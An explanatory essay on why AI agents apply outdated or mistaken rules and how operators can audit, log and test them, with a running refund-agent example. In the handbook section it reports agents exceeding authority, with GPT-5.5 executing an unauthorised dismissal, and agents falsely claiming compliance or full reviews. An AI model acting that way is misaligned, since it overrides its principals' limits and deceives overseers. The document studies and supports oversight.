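An agent's early steps can determine its answer long before it finishes. Mehta and Datta (2026), in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, ran Llama 3.1 70B ten times on each of 100 questions. The model answered 64 questions correctly on every run and 23 incorrectly on every run. The researchers also compared the model's activations (the numbers it computes as it processes text) at the fourth step of each run. On questions where the activations were more alike across runs, the number of steps varied less.

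Similar activations showed that the model's behavior was stable, but not that it was correct, because they were about as similar on questions the model kept getting wrong as on those it usually got right. Much of the pattern was explained by the text the agent had retrieved. Runs that had read similar passages behaved similarly, and once the researchers accounted for this overlap, similar activations had no further predictive value. If ten runs of a refund agent all retrieve the same help page, their agreement may show little more than that the search tool works reliably.

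Mehta and Datta also told the agent, partway through, to commit to a reasoning strategy. Its runs varied 28% less than with a neutral instruction of the same length, though the difference from the ordinary agent was not statistically significant. The instruction did not improve accuracy.

Retries within one session have a further problem, because the agent can see its earlier attempts. In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) tested six small models and found that they tended to repeat an action after seeing an error message saying it had failed. Given four possible actions, the average probability of choosing the failed one rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 after it. Most of the increase came from the failed command appearing in the text, whatever the message said about it. Telling the model not to repeat the command did not help.

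Deleting the failed attempt made exact repeats 2.6 times as frequent, because it put the agent back in the situation that had produced the failure. Replacing the command with a description of what went wrong removed about three quarters of the effect. The largest of these models had 1.7 billion parameters. Most commercial agents use far larger models, and the size of the effect may be different in those.

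*Why Retrying Fails* (2026) models the same dependence between attempts, in which a failed attempt that stays in view raises the error rate of the next one. According to Gumaan, the model's fit to coding data implies that assuming independent retries would overestimate the chance of success within three attempts by 17.4 percentage points. Agents can recover when they learn something new. In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026), agents that made a new plan after exploring a website completed substantially more of their subgoals. But when a refund agent pays a late request, the payment goes through without an error message, so the agent learns nothing that would prompt a new plan.

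### Confidence that depends on a premise

An agent's stated confidence is well calibrated if it matches how often the agent is right, so about 90% of the decisions it makes with 90% confidence should be correct. But its confidence depends on what it takes for granted. A refund agent that mistakenly assumes a 30-day window and counts days accurately may be 99% confident in paying a request made on day 20. That confidence is reasonable given its assumption, but the payment is still wrong.

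The agent's confidence in the decision should account for the chance that the premise is false. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the shop has shortened its window and day 20 is now too late. Confidence in the payment should then be about 0.9 × 0.99, or 89%. An agent that takes its policy document as given leaves out the 0.9. If the operator asks whether it is sure, it will answer 99%, which is its confidence that it applied the document correctly, but the operator may think it has also judged whether the document is current.

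Even perfect calibration might not help an operator find the errors. The refund agent is right on 88% of requests. If it reported 88% confidence in every decision, it would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence would not help distinguish mistaken refunds from correct ones (its AUROC would be 0.5).

In Mehta's study of question answering, three models rated their confidence from 0 to 100 after each run, on 100 questions. These ratings were little or no better than chance at detecting wrong answers, with an AUROC of 0.48 to 0.55, where 0.5 is chance. Agreement between runs had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.74 on the same questions, and adding the confidence ratings to it did not improve detection.

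Self-assessment has worked better in some other settings. *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2026) tested five models on four sets of tool-use tasks. After each task, the model read the transcript and judged whether it had succeeded. On a general tool-use benchmark, the probability it gave to "True" predicted success with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.85. On simulated airline customer service, where the agent has to apply a written policy, the AUROC was 0.23 to 0.66. With only 50 airline tasks, the individual scores are imprecise, but a method that scores below chance (0.5) for some models is a poor safeguard.

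Comparing repeated runs gave the best results on the airline tasks for four of the five models, with scores as high as 0.87. But GPT-4o mini completed only 11% of telecom support tasks, and a measure of whether its runs reached the same outcome had an AUROC of only 0.34 on them, worse than chance. Most of the runs had failed, so when two runs agreed, both had usually failed. The measure's usefulness depended on the agent being right fairly often.

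In all of these tests, the model that assessed the transcript had the same policy document as the agent. That was reasonable because the benchmark's policy was correct. If the agent's document were outdated, a model given the same document would check the refund against the 30-day window and find no fault with it.

*The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) found that tools for gathering evidence, such as web search, systematically made agents overconfident. An agent that finds the old help page can quote it, so it may reasonably appear more certain than one that is guessing.

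### Models that grade their own output

Many systems have a model review its own work before acting on it. A refund agent might draft a decision and then check it against the rules. If it uses a mistaken 30-day refund window for both steps, it will approve its own draft, and the system will record a successful check.

Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, measured how often models agree with themselves. They asked a model to produce something with a given property, then asked the same model whether the result had it. For example, a model rewrote a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became the right answer, then answered the rewritten question. The researchers ran 12 such tests on 10 models, covering 491 concepts. Agreement varied widely between models and tests.

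The researchers then found that more self-consistent models tended to reproduce more medical mistakes that doctors had confirmed as real errors, even after adjusting for scores on a medical exam benchmark. In their statistical model, going from chance-level to perfect self-agreement roughly tripled the odds of reproducing a mistake. This result was statistically significant (p = 0.036).

A correlation across ten models is weak evidence. Four of the ten came from OpenAI, so they may share traits unrelated to consistency. A model that tends to say yes, for instance, would approve more of its own output and might also go along with more bad medical suggestions. The researchers acknowledge that they have not fully separated this tendency from consistency. The association was also much weaker without the test of whether a model would approve a correct answer with incomplete reasoning.

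The association also disappeared within individual models, where the concepts a model applied most consistently were not noticeably more prone to mistakes than the others. The study is therefore a good reason not to choose the most self-consistent model on the assumption that it is the safest. It doesn't show that making a model more consistent would cause mistakes, and it doesn't give an operator a way to find which of an agent's rules are wrong.

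### A second model as checker

A different model may not share the first one's errors. Tan and colleagues took questions on which Qwen2.5-7B made a self-consistent error and counted how often another model made the same error. The overlap was highest, at 28.7%, with a larger model from the same series on science questions, and ranged from 5.4% to 22.4% in the other comparisons.

They used this difference to build a better detector. They gave the first model's answer to a second model and used a small classifier to detect signs of error in the second model's activations. They then combined its score with that of a similar classifier for the first model. On self-consistent errors, AUROC rose from 0.75–0.86 with the first model alone to 0.81–0.93 with both. The method needs access to activations and a set of answers already marked as right or wrong.

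The 28.7% figure includes only cases where the second model gave the same wrong answer in every sample, so a model that made the same error nine times out of ten did not count. Overlap is much higher under looser measures. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, though multiple-choice questions raise the overlap because they offer few wrong answers. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but the vote did not always produce that model's answer.

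Kohli measured how much independent evidence a panel of models provides. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their errors were so correlated that the panel was worth about 2.2 independent votes. All nine agreed on 319 of 1,000 items and were right on 90.9% of those, compared with the 99.99% expected if their errors had been independent. A few of these errors may be matters of interpretation, because Kohli took the majority view of 100 human annotators as the right answer, and people disagree on some items for good reasons. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reached a similar result with a different panel, in which ten models were worth about 3.5 independent votes.

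Using better models may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated between more accurate models, and between models from the same developer. Choosing a checker from a different developer should therefore help somewhat, but the benefit can be small. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) had pairs of open models judge the same claims as true or false. Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another way of reading the models' judgments, it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

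Their formula explains why. If two models have error rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, then both are wrong at a rate of

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

Some of the overlap between two models' errors would occur by chance, and a more diverse pair reduces only the rest. A checker from another model family could cancel out this gain if it makes more errors of its own.

The same formula applies when both models read the same wrong document. Suppose a second model reviews every refund decision, and each model would be wrong on 12% of requests. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 0.12 × 0.12, or 1.4%, of requests, and the reviewer would catch most of the mistaken refunds. If both rely on the old help page, they are wrong on the same requests. The correlation is then 1, the formula gives 0.0144 + 0.1056 = 0.12, and the reviewer approves all 1,200 mistaken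 refunds.

Using very different models would not change this result. In Devanathan and colleagues' audit-log test, the builders ran on different models but read the same incomplete documents, and most of their support agents made the same error. Tan and colleagues found the low overlap on questions that models answered from memory, where a second model has different training. A second model is therefore most likely to help when the mistaken rule comes from the first model's training, and least likely when it comes from a document that both use. An operator who doesn't yet know that a rule is wrong will rarely know which case applies.

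Gorbett and colleagues also devised a check that needs no answer key. They gave each model a claim and its opposite, such as that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them, so two models that do this must share an error. The check misses models that accept the false claim and reject the true one. For example, two refund agents with the old help page would both accept the false claim that the window is 30 days and reject the correct claim that it is 14, so the check would find no contradiction.

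## What an audit certifies when the reference is out of date

An auditor who works from the shop's old 30-day policy will approve the 1,200 mistaken refunds, just as a second model reading that policy would. To conclude that an agent acted correctly, an auditor has to establish that the record is complete, that each action conforms to the reference (whatever the auditor compares it with), and that the reference is the policy in force.

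| What the auditor must establish | A way to check it | Result for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| The record is complete | Match the agent's log with customers' requests and the payment company's refunds | True: all 10,000 requests and 8,200 refunds appear |
| Each decision conforms to the reference | Compare the decisions with the 30-day document | True for all 10,000 |
| The reference is the policy in force | Ask whoever sets the policy for the current version and its start date | False: the window is 14 days |

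### Intact logs with missing entries

Operators often protect logs with a hash chain. Each entry includes a code computed from the entry before it, so anyone who alters an old entry breaks the links that follow. But if the newest entries disappear, the remaining links are intact, so the chain still passes verification.

Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, tested a service that permits or blocks an agent's tool calls and saves each decision to a chain of records before sending it. In 70 runs with a total of 155,946 requests, Shaw crashed, froze and disconnected parts of the system, and every decision the service returned was in the chain. For comparison, Shaw set the database to confirm each entry before writing it to disk. In five runs, crashes erased seven decisions that the agent's software had already received, but every chain still passed verification.

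Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, recommends comparing an agent's log with a record the agent doesn't write. In an invented example, an agent's signed log lists three emails with attachments, but the company's mail gateway shows four. The agent may have left one out of its log, or a person may have sent the fourth from the same account. Zhao also cites an experiment in which a hash chain over an agent system's own log caught none of 28 planted omissions and fabrications, while a log outside the system caught them all.

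These methods could make the shop's auditor confident of having all 8,200 refunds, but they wouldn't help the auditor discover that 1,200 of them broke the current policy.

### A lender that kept checking customers

*Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) describes a real case of an outdated reference at a US consumer lender. The lender used AI agents for "know your customer" checks, which verify applicants' identities. One agent coordinated four others, which verified identity documents, fetched credit data, checked whether certain payment rules applied, and decided whether the applicant needed extra verification. Before the agents, the lender handled about 100 cases a day, and each typically took two to three days. With them, it resolved about four in five cases the same day and sent the rest to human reviewers, who finished within a week.

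The lender's compliance team then changed the policy to exempt applicants with credit scores above a threshold from the extra verification. An automated feed delivered the new document, but the agents could not retrieve it until a person had approved it. In the meantime, they kept retrieving the old version and putting exempt applicants through the extra verification.

The lender's internal auditors found the problem, which neither the agents nor the staff who monitored them had noticed. This isn't surprising, since the agents were retrieving an approved document and applying it as written. The error was also on the side of caution. Nobody got credit without enough checks, but some customers were inconvenienced needlessly, and Guda and colleagues note that this could raise a concern under US consumer-protection law.

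This is one account by practitioners, and the lender's records are confidential, so outsiders cannot verify it. The paper doesn't give the number of customers affected or the length of the delay. It is also inconsistent about the approval step. One passage describes it as part of the remedy that followed the failure, while another attributes the failure to the wait for approval.

It is also unclear whether the agents' rule was mistaken. They were applying a withdrawn rule if a policy takes effect when the compliance team issues it, but they were right to keep applying the old one if a policy takes effect only after approval. The auditors treated the old rule as withdrawn. Guda and colleagues agree when they discuss the failure, but elsewhere they describe the approval delay as "a deliberate control rather than a defect". Before anyone can audit against a policy, the organisation has to decide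 which event puts it into force.

### What the audit theorem proves

The same paper proposes an automated audit and proves a theorem about it. The audit reads every recorded event in a case and returns one of three results: complete, incomplete or failed. The theorem states that the result is "complete" if and only if the case meets five conditions:

- Every event carries the same case number.
- The agent used only the tools that its role allows.
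- Every policy it consulted was approved and in effect at the time.
- No personal data reached the language model.
- An auditor can reconstruct the basis for the decision from the case number alone.

The proof goes through the audit's tests one at a time. A case that meets all five conditions passes every test, and if it breaks any of them, at least one test stops the audit before it can return "complete". Much of this holds by construction, because the last test checks whether the case satisfies the conditions, so the theorem is more useful for the assumptions it makes explicit than for its conclusion.

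The most important one here concerns the policy condition. For each policy version p that the agent consulted at time t, the audit checks

approved(p) and effective(p, t).

The audit gets both answers from the lender's own policy store. The theorem assumes that those answers are correct, which Guda and colleagues call "oracle correctness". (An oracle is a source that a procedure trusts without checking.) If the store lists a withdrawn policy as approved and in effect, the audit accepts it. Guda and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem certifies only consistency with the oracles, not that the oracles are right, and that an auditor may be able to reconstruct a case fully and still find a wrong decision in it.

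The paper's procedure for retrieving a policy shows how the lender's failure could pass this audit. The procedure:

1. collects all versions of the policy for the task and jurisdiction;
2. keeps the approved ones;
3. keeps those whose start date has passed and whose expiry date has not;
4. picks the highest version number;
5. confirms that nobody has altered the text.

Step 2 excludes the lender's new policy because nobody has approved it yet. The old policy passes every step unless someone has entered an expiry date for it. Without that date, the audit would find an approved policy, apparently in effect, supporting each unnecessary check, and could return "complete" for every affected customer.

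The theorem also assumes that every tool call passes through the control point, that the log includes every field the audit tests, that the software that removes personal data runs in a permitted location, and that nobody can rewrite the log. Guda and colleagues consider calls that bypass the control point the main practical danger. In the lender's case, however, all four assumptions could have held.

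### Going by effective dates

Guda and colleagues propose a repair in which the system first selects policies by the dates their authors set. If a new version has arrived but nobody has approved it, the system treats the old version as about to be replaced and sends the affected cases to human reviewers. The agent never acts on unapproved text, and it no longer applies the old text automatically.

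Suppose the shop's 14-day policy takes effect on 1 June. The document arrives on 28 May, but the manager doesn't approve it until the morning of 6 June. Under the original procedure, the agent applies the 30-day window for the first five days of June. At 1,200 mistaken refunds a month, or 40 a day, it makes about 200 errors. Under the repair, a person decides those 200 requests.

The reviewers' workload depends on which cases count as affected. They get 40 a day if the system can pick out requests made 15 to 30 days after delivery, and about 333 if it has to send them every refund request. *VeriWeave Govern* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026) describes a method that could help, in which an operator runs stored cases through a new policy before activating it and lists the decisions that change.

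The repair could also leave some applicants worse off for a while. Human review at the lender took up to a week, so an applicant might avoid an unnecessary check but wait longer for a decision. Guda and colleagues have built the repair into a demonstration that uses synthetic data, but they don't report using it at the lender.

Mohsenzadegan and colleagues distinguish the date a rule becomes known from the date it starts to apply. If the shop's agent switched to the 14-day window as soon as the document arrived on 28 May, it would wrongly refuse some customers for four days. Some cases also straddle a change. A customer who received a parcel on 15 May and asks for a refund on 4 June is on day 20, which is too late under the new window, but the shop may have promised the old window to everyone who bought before June. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (2026) therefore proposes selecting a policy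 version only if its date, scope and transition rule all fit the case.

None of this helps if the new policy never reaches the system. If the manager announces the 14-day window in an email and nobody files the document, the store has no pending version to trigger a review.

### Agents that break a handbook they can quote

The lender's agents followed an out-of-date document. Agents also often fail to follow the right document when they have it. In *HANDBOOK.md*, Panavas, Minus and colleagues (2026) gave agents 65 office tasks at ten fictional companies, such as dealing with the day's unread emails. For each task, agents had to follow a handbook of 20 to 124 pages. The researchers changed the rules from task to task, so an agent couldn't succeed by remembering a handbook it had seen before. Programs checked whether the agent had done everything required and nothing forbidden.

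On the July 2026 leaderboard, the best of 30 model configurations, Claude Fable 5 at its highest reasoning setting, met every criterion in 36.2% of attempts. Most leading configurations scored below 25%. In an earlier round, allowing one missed criterion roughly doubled the leaders' scores, which means many of the failed attempts missed only one criterion.

In one task, the handbook required lab results from the past six months and prohibited submitting a request to the insurer if the results had expired. The results in the file were one day too old. Gemini 3.5 Flash submitted the request without opening the lab file, then reported that it had handled the case "strictly according to the Standard Operating Procedure". In another task, only two named people could authorise a dismissal. A vice-president who was not one of them emailed an order to dismiss an employee, and GPT-5.5 carried it out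 in every attempt the researchers examined. In one of those attempts, it searched for the required authorisation, found none, and went ahead anyway.

In nearly every failed attempt, the agent ended by confidently stating that it had followed the handbook, often citing the sections it had broken. Panavas and colleagues call the agent's own report the least reliable part of the record.

An ordinary audit can catch this kind of failure, because an auditor who compares the handbook with the lab date can see that the agent broke the rule and that its report of compliance is false. If the lender's agents had reported that they followed the policy document, the report would have been true. An auditor with the same document would have confirmed it, and would have needed a different document to find the error.

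The two failures can still overlap. Like the over-cautious poker agent, GPT-5.5 may have been following an unstated rule of its own, such as "do what senior managers ask". Two of the tasks also included an outdated copy of the handbook, which is closer to the lender's situation, but the published scores combine these two with the other 63.

Other studies differ on how far auditors can trust agents' reports. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents left at least one required file unread in 67.9% of runs. Depending on the model, 59% to 96% of these incomplete runs ended in a report that claimed a full review or didn't disclose the gap. But *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) found that simulated banking agents claimed to have completed an action they hadn't taken in only 0.1% of episodes. They much more often denied an action they had taken. Both results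 can be true, because an agent may report accurately which payments it made but not how thoroughly it checked the rules. Either way, an auditor needs records of what the agent did.

### What a log must contain

A complete list of actions isn't enough to trace a wrong premise, because an entry that contains only "refund approved" doesn't show where the agent got its rule.

Zhao sets out what people must agree on before they can check a claim such as "the agent follows our refund policy". They must name the policy and its version, the actions and period the claim covers, the records that would settle it and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. The verdict is "supported" if the records cover every relevant action and each one conforms, "contradicted" if they show a violation, and "undecidable" if a necessary record is missing. A claim can be "supported" even when the named version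 is out of date. If the shop and its auditor agree to test the agent against version 3, the 30-day policy, that will be the verdict.

*Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) proposes ten questions that the record of any institutional decision should answer. Two are especially useful for finding mistaken rules. One is which rule the decision-maker applied and how. The other is what must stay true for the decision to hold. A record that answers this one gives the auditor a specific fact to check, such as whether a policy version is still current.

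Brandes separates the quality of a record from the quality of the decision it describes. An accurate, detailed record of a wrong decision can help a reviewer find the error. A false record, however, can pass every automatic check on its format. In one test, a standard format check accepted a record whose claim, rule, scope and limits were all blank.

The table applies these ideas to one refund. It also draws on Guda and colleagues, who log the policy document's identifier, version and retrieval time.

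| What the log should contain | Example | What it helps an auditor find |
|---|---|---|
| The facts the agent used | The customer asked 20 days after delivery | A false date |
| The policy version and when the agent retrieved it | Refund policy, version 3, at 10:02 | Other decisions that relied on the same version |
| How the agent applied the rule | 20 days is within 30 | A misreading or miscount |
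| What must remain true | Version 3 is still in force | A policy that has since changed |
| Notes the agent took from memory | None | An old note that supplied the rule |
| The result, from a separate system | The payment company sent the refund | A decision that never took effect |

Even this log would not prove what caused the refund, because an agent can retrieve the 14-day policy and still act on a 30-day window from its training. The log narrows the possibilities, but an investigator may still have to test the agent directly.

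Organisations may not record this much. Brandes examined 25 published explanations of content-moderation decisions from 25 online platforms in the European Union. The EU database has no field for what a decision depends on, nor for three of Brandes's other questions. The platforms could have covered any of these four questions in free-text comments, but only two of the 25 did.

A good log should also show how the agent resolved conflicts between sources. *CAGE-1* (Sure, 2026) gives an invented example in which a manager asks an HR agent about an employee's leave request. The agent retrieves an outdated leave policy, its memory contains an exception made for someone else, and a stricter rule applies where the employee works. The agent should set aside the outdated policy and the exception, apply the current policy and the local rule, and refer any request for an exception to a person. The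 log should record how current each source was, the employee's location, why the agent ignored the earlier exception and why it referred the request. This works because the agent has an approved source that conflicts with the outdated policy. Without that source, it would have no such conflict to record.

### Which audits check the reference

Some audits check that the reference is current, and the shop's auditor may seem to have done a poor job by not doing so. The lender's internal auditors, for example, recognised that the agents' policy was out of date. Zhao notes that under ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance work, practitioners must consider whether their criteria are suitable before they accept an engagement. A withdrawn policy should fail that test, provided that the practitioner learns about the newer one.

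Automated audits are more likely to take the reference as given. Guda and colleagues propose an audit that takes the policy store as correct. The system in *VeriWeave Govern* can replay an old decision under the policy version that governed it, which shows whether the system would decide the same way again. All 10,000 of the shop's decisions could pass such a replay under the 30-day policy. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues say that their system enforces the policies an organisation chooses to encode and doesn't determine whether the organisation complies with the law. These tools are useful for what they test, but an operator could easily mistake a clean result for evidence that the policy is current.

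Checking one rule is easy. The shop's auditor could ask the manager how long the refund window is and would then find 1,200 errors a month. A company with a 124-page handbook has far more rules to check and has to recheck them whenever they change. The auditor also has to get the reference from somewhere other than the agent's own store, or the audit will only compare the old policy with itself. Zhao's advice to use a second source for the agent's actions also applies to its policies.

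An operator could automate part of this by checking the policy version before each action. *Deny Without Disabling* (2026) tested such a check on 240 cases, half of which involved an authorised action. The check blocked wrong actions but could also withhold authorised ones, because rejecting an outdated proposal doesn't produce a correct one. If the shop blocked every refund that relied on version 3, it would stop the mistaken payments on day 20 but also the payments on day 10, which both versions allow.

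Keeping good records takes server time and can require software changes. In Shaw's system, saving each decision took about 45% of the server time per decision when traffic was light, and one customer organisation could typically make 58.5 decisions a second. Those figures come from a single laptop, but even at that speed the shop could record a month of refund decisions in under three minutes. Changing existing software may be a greater burden. The lender had to modify every tool its agents used so that each call carried a case number, and then retest them.

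For a business like the shop, the main demand is probably on the time of people who know the current policy. They have to confirm the reference, decide cases while a new version awaits approval, and review a sample of decisions. The sample must be larger if the shop wants to catch rarer errors.

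## Working out which rule an agent follows by changing the case

An operator who cannot work out an agent's rule from its log can test the agent by giving it new requests in a copy of the system where no money moves. The operator has to choose these requests carefully, because any finite set of decisions fits more than one rule.

The philosopher Saul Kripke gave an example in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose someone has never added a number as large as 57. All their past answers fit addition, but they also fit "quus", an invented operation that gives the same result as addition when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. For 68 + 57, addition gives 125 and quus gives 5, and the past answers don't show which operation the person was using. Anyone can make a rival to a rule in this way, by changing its result for a case that nobody has tried. Kripke went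 on to question whether any fact settles what people mean by their words, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* explains, but the narrower point about evidence doesn't depend on that argument.

The refund agent's record has the same weakness. The 14-day and 30-day rules agree on every request made in the first 14 days or after day 30, so 8,800 of the month's 10,000 decisions fit both. A tester could not tell from those 8,800 alone which rule the agent was using.

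### Discriminating cases

A discriminating case is one on which two candidate rules give different decisions. A request made on day 20 is such a case, because the 14-day rule refuses it and the 30-day rule pays it. Both rules pay a request made on day 10, so decisions about day 10 don't help the tester choose between them, however many there are.

One payment could still be a slip. Suppose the tester initially sees a 10% chance that the agent has the old rule, and that an agent with either rule breaks its rule 5% of the time. After one payment on day 20, this chance rises to 68%, and after two it is about 98%. This calculation assumes that slips are independent. An agent that misreads one particular request would misread it every time, so testing days 17, 20 and 26 is better than running the same request three times.

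If the agent pays a request made on day 20, that is evidence against the 14-day rule, but it doesn't establish the 30-day rule, because the agent would also pay under a 45-day window or with no limit at all. A request made on day 31 separates the 30-day rule from those two, because the agent would refuse it under the 30-day rule and pay it under either of the others.

A tester has reason to try day 20 only if they already suspect that the agent applies the wrong refund window. Even then, testing the window would not reveal that the agent wrongly refuses every return of one model of headphones.

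Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, showed that models can learn different rules from the same kind of evidence. They trained 270 small models to accept or reject strings of brackets. Every training string either had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and nested them properly, or did neither. A model could therefore succeed by counting brackets or by checking their nesting, and all 270 reached at least 99% accuracy on strings like these. The researchers then tested the models on 1,000 strings for which the two rules give different answers.

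| String | Counting rule | Nesting rule | First-symbol rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| `((` | Reject | Reject | Accept |
| `())(` | Accept | Reject | Accept |
| `)(` | Accept | Reject | Reject |

Some models followed the counting rule and others the nesting rule. A small third group accepted any string that began with an opening bracket, which the researchers had not planned for. These models can't have used that rule on ordinary strings, because it wrongly accepts half of the ones they should reject. Like quus, they followed one rule on familiar cases and another elsewhere.

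No single string in the table separates all three rules. A tester who tried only strings like `())(` would have mistaken the first-symbol models for counting models. Li and colleagues found the third group by comparing answers across many different strings. Their models had at most three layers and only classified brackets, so the study provides little evidence about how often agents learn unexpected rules. It does show that near-perfect results on ordinary cases aren't enough to identify the rule a model follows.

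### Varying cases without a rival rule

A tester with no alternative rule in mind can vary one feature of a request, keep the rest fixed, and look for the point where the decision changes. If the agent uses a single cutoff between day 0 and day 63, six requests are enough to find it, because each one can halve the remaining possibilities. A tester who had never thought of a 30-day rule would still find that the agent pays on day 30 and refuses on day 31. Anyone who knows the current policy would then see the error.

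This quick search can miss exceptions. For example, an agent might apply the 14-day window to most orders and a longer one to orders above $500. To find that exception, the tester has to vary dates and amounts together. Sixty dates, five amounts and four types of customer make 1,200 combinations, and ten runs of each would take 12,000 requests, more than the shop receives in a month. Testing each amount and customer type only on dates near suspected cutoffs needs fewer requests.

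It also helps to vary features that the policy doesn't mention. Suppose the policy doesn't mention loyalty, but the agent pays a day-20 request from a long-standing customer and refuses the same request from a new one. The agent is then using a rule that isn't in the policy. The tester can find this rule without guessing it in advance, but only by thinking to vary loyalty. Similarly, a mistaken rule about gift cards would stay hidden if every test order were for clothing.

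### Changing a premise instead of the case

Varying the case can show that an agent applies a 30-day window, but not where the window came from. For that, the tester can keep the case fixed and change a premise. Peng and colleagues built a system called StateWise that does this for the stored memory of coding agents. It works between the agent's proposal of an action and the action itself:

1. The agent proposes an action with outside effects, such as changing a shared repository.
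2. StateWise picks out the stored records that bear on the action's target, details or scope.
3. It removes or alters one of these records, leaves everything else alone, and has the agent plan again.
4. It compares the new proposal with the original. If they differ, the record influenced the action.
5. It verifies the influential records, along with any important ones whose influence is unclear. It looks first at each record's date, source and scope, then inspects the repository or computing environment without changing anything. If the fact concerns a developer's intentions, it asks the developer.
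6. It corrects the defective records and keeps the old values and the evidence for the change.
7. The agent plans again from the corrected records, and a separate check decides whether the new action can go ahead.

If StateWise can neither confirm nor correct a record that the action depends on, it stops the agent. In the force-push example, it finds that the branch is protected and corrects the record. The agent then opens a pull request, which lets other developers review the change before it enters the branch.

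The paper defines influence formally. Let plan(T, S) be the action the agent proposes for task T when it has retrieved the set of records S. Let S′ be the same set with only record r removed or changed. The record is decision-critical if

plan(T, S′) ≠ plan(T, S).

A decision-critical record can be right or wrong, and whether a record is decision-critical depends on the task and the change. If a tester changes the refund window in the agent's notes from 30 days to 14, the agent still pays a request made on day 10, so the note looks irrelevant. But the agent now refuses a request made on day 20, which it would have paid before the change. Testers therefore need cases that show whether a decision depends on a premise, as well as cases that distinguish between rules.

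To put their definition of a failure into symbols, Peng and colleagues compare the record r with r\*, its authoritative and currently valid counterpart. Let a be the action the agent proposes with r, and a\* the action it proposes with r\* when everything else is the same. The failure occurs when

D(r, T) = 1, a ≠ a\* and J(a) = 0.

D is 1 if the record is defective. J is 1 if the action achieves the task's goal without breaking a safety rule, and 0 otherwise. The definition doesn't require a\* to be a good action. An agent with the right record may make a different mistake, so correcting the record won't always prevent a bad outcome.

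### The evidence for StateWise

Peng and colleagues first looked for the problem in 100 coding sessions from SWE-chat, a collection of real users' work with coding agents. A language model found 60 candidate chains in which an agent relied on an earlier fact despite evidence against it, and doing so had a visible consequence, such as a failed task or a correction from the user. The researchers checked the cited passages and their order, and kept 40 of the chains.

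This suggests that the problem occurs in real use, but the sessions came mainly from one family of agents, and nobody reran them with the record corrected. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that a transcript cannot show whether something caused a failure or merely accompanied it. They would require a tester to restore the agent to its earlier state, change only the history it sees, and let it continue. Transcripts are also hard to judge, and Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, cites a benchmark on which the best method identified the step that caused a failure only about 14% of the time.

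The controlled experiment is stronger evidence. It used 150 coding tasks, of which 125 required an action and 25 required the agent to stop. GPT-5.6 Sol did the planning. The researchers gave it the relevant memory record, a corrupted version of it, or no record, and kept the rest of the task the same.

| Condition | Correct and safe outcomes | Correct and safe, tasks requiring action | Tasks with an unsafe action |
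|---|---|---|---|
| Correct record | 80.7% | 76.8% | 0% |
| Corrupted record | 38.7% | 27.2% | 42.7% |
| Record removed | 45.3% | 35.2% | 9.3% |
| Corrupted record, with StateWise | 93.3% | 92.8% | 0% |

One wrong record lowered the agent's score by 42 percentage points. Deleting the record prevented most of the unsafe actions, but the agent then lacked information it needed and still failed most tasks. StateWise did better than the unaided agent did with a correct record, so repairing the record probably doesn't explain the whole improvement. StateWise also gathers new evidence, can question the developer, and checks the final action, so the gap between 38.7% and 93.3% reflects these steps as well as the repair.

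Simpler remedies were much less effective. Asking for approval before each action prevented unsafe actions, but only 36.0% of outcomes were correct because the agent often did nothing. On a separate set of 150 tasks, the researchers told the agent to inspect its workspace and refresh its information. It did so on 105 tasks, and 42.0% of outcomes across all 150 were correct, compared with 88.7% for StateWise.

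The researchers also removed parts of StateWise one at a time on the original 150 tasks.

| Part removed | Fall in correct outcomes | Correct outcomes that remained |
|---|---|---|
| Verifying records | 78.7 points | About 15% |
| Saving corrections | 76.7 points | About 17% |
| Finding influential records | 53.3 points | 40% |
| Matching evidence to the right record and scope | 27.3 points | 66% |
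| Planning again | 2.7 points | About 91% |
| Checking the final action | 2.7 points | About 91% |

The two largest falls are hard to interpret. Without verification or saved corrections, StateWise completed none of the tasks that required an action, and did worse overall than an unaided agent with the corrupted record. It probably stopped whenever it couldn't resolve a doubtful record, so these figures partly measure how cautious the rest of the system is. Removing the search for influential records also switched off the later repairs, which explains why the score fell almost to the unaided agent's. The experiment therefore shows that the parts depend on one another, but not that testing records one by one works better than verifying every record the agent retrieves.

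Corrections carried over to later tasks. In 32 sequences of four tasks, the researchers cleared the conversation and workspace between tasks and kept only the memory. When StateWise could repair the corrupted record during the first task, the agent completed 92.7% of the later tasks correctly and safely, compared with 1.0% when the corrupted record stayed in place.

The extra planning takes time and money. An agent with five candidate records needs at least seven plans for one action: the original, one for each altered record, and one after the repair. Verification and questions to the developer add to the time and expense. Peng and colleagues define measures for model calls, text processed and user interactions, but they don't report totals, so an operator can't work out the cost per prevented error. A shop could save a lot by testing only a few cases that distinguish between possible rules,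 instead of every request, since a mistaken rule affects many requests in the same way.

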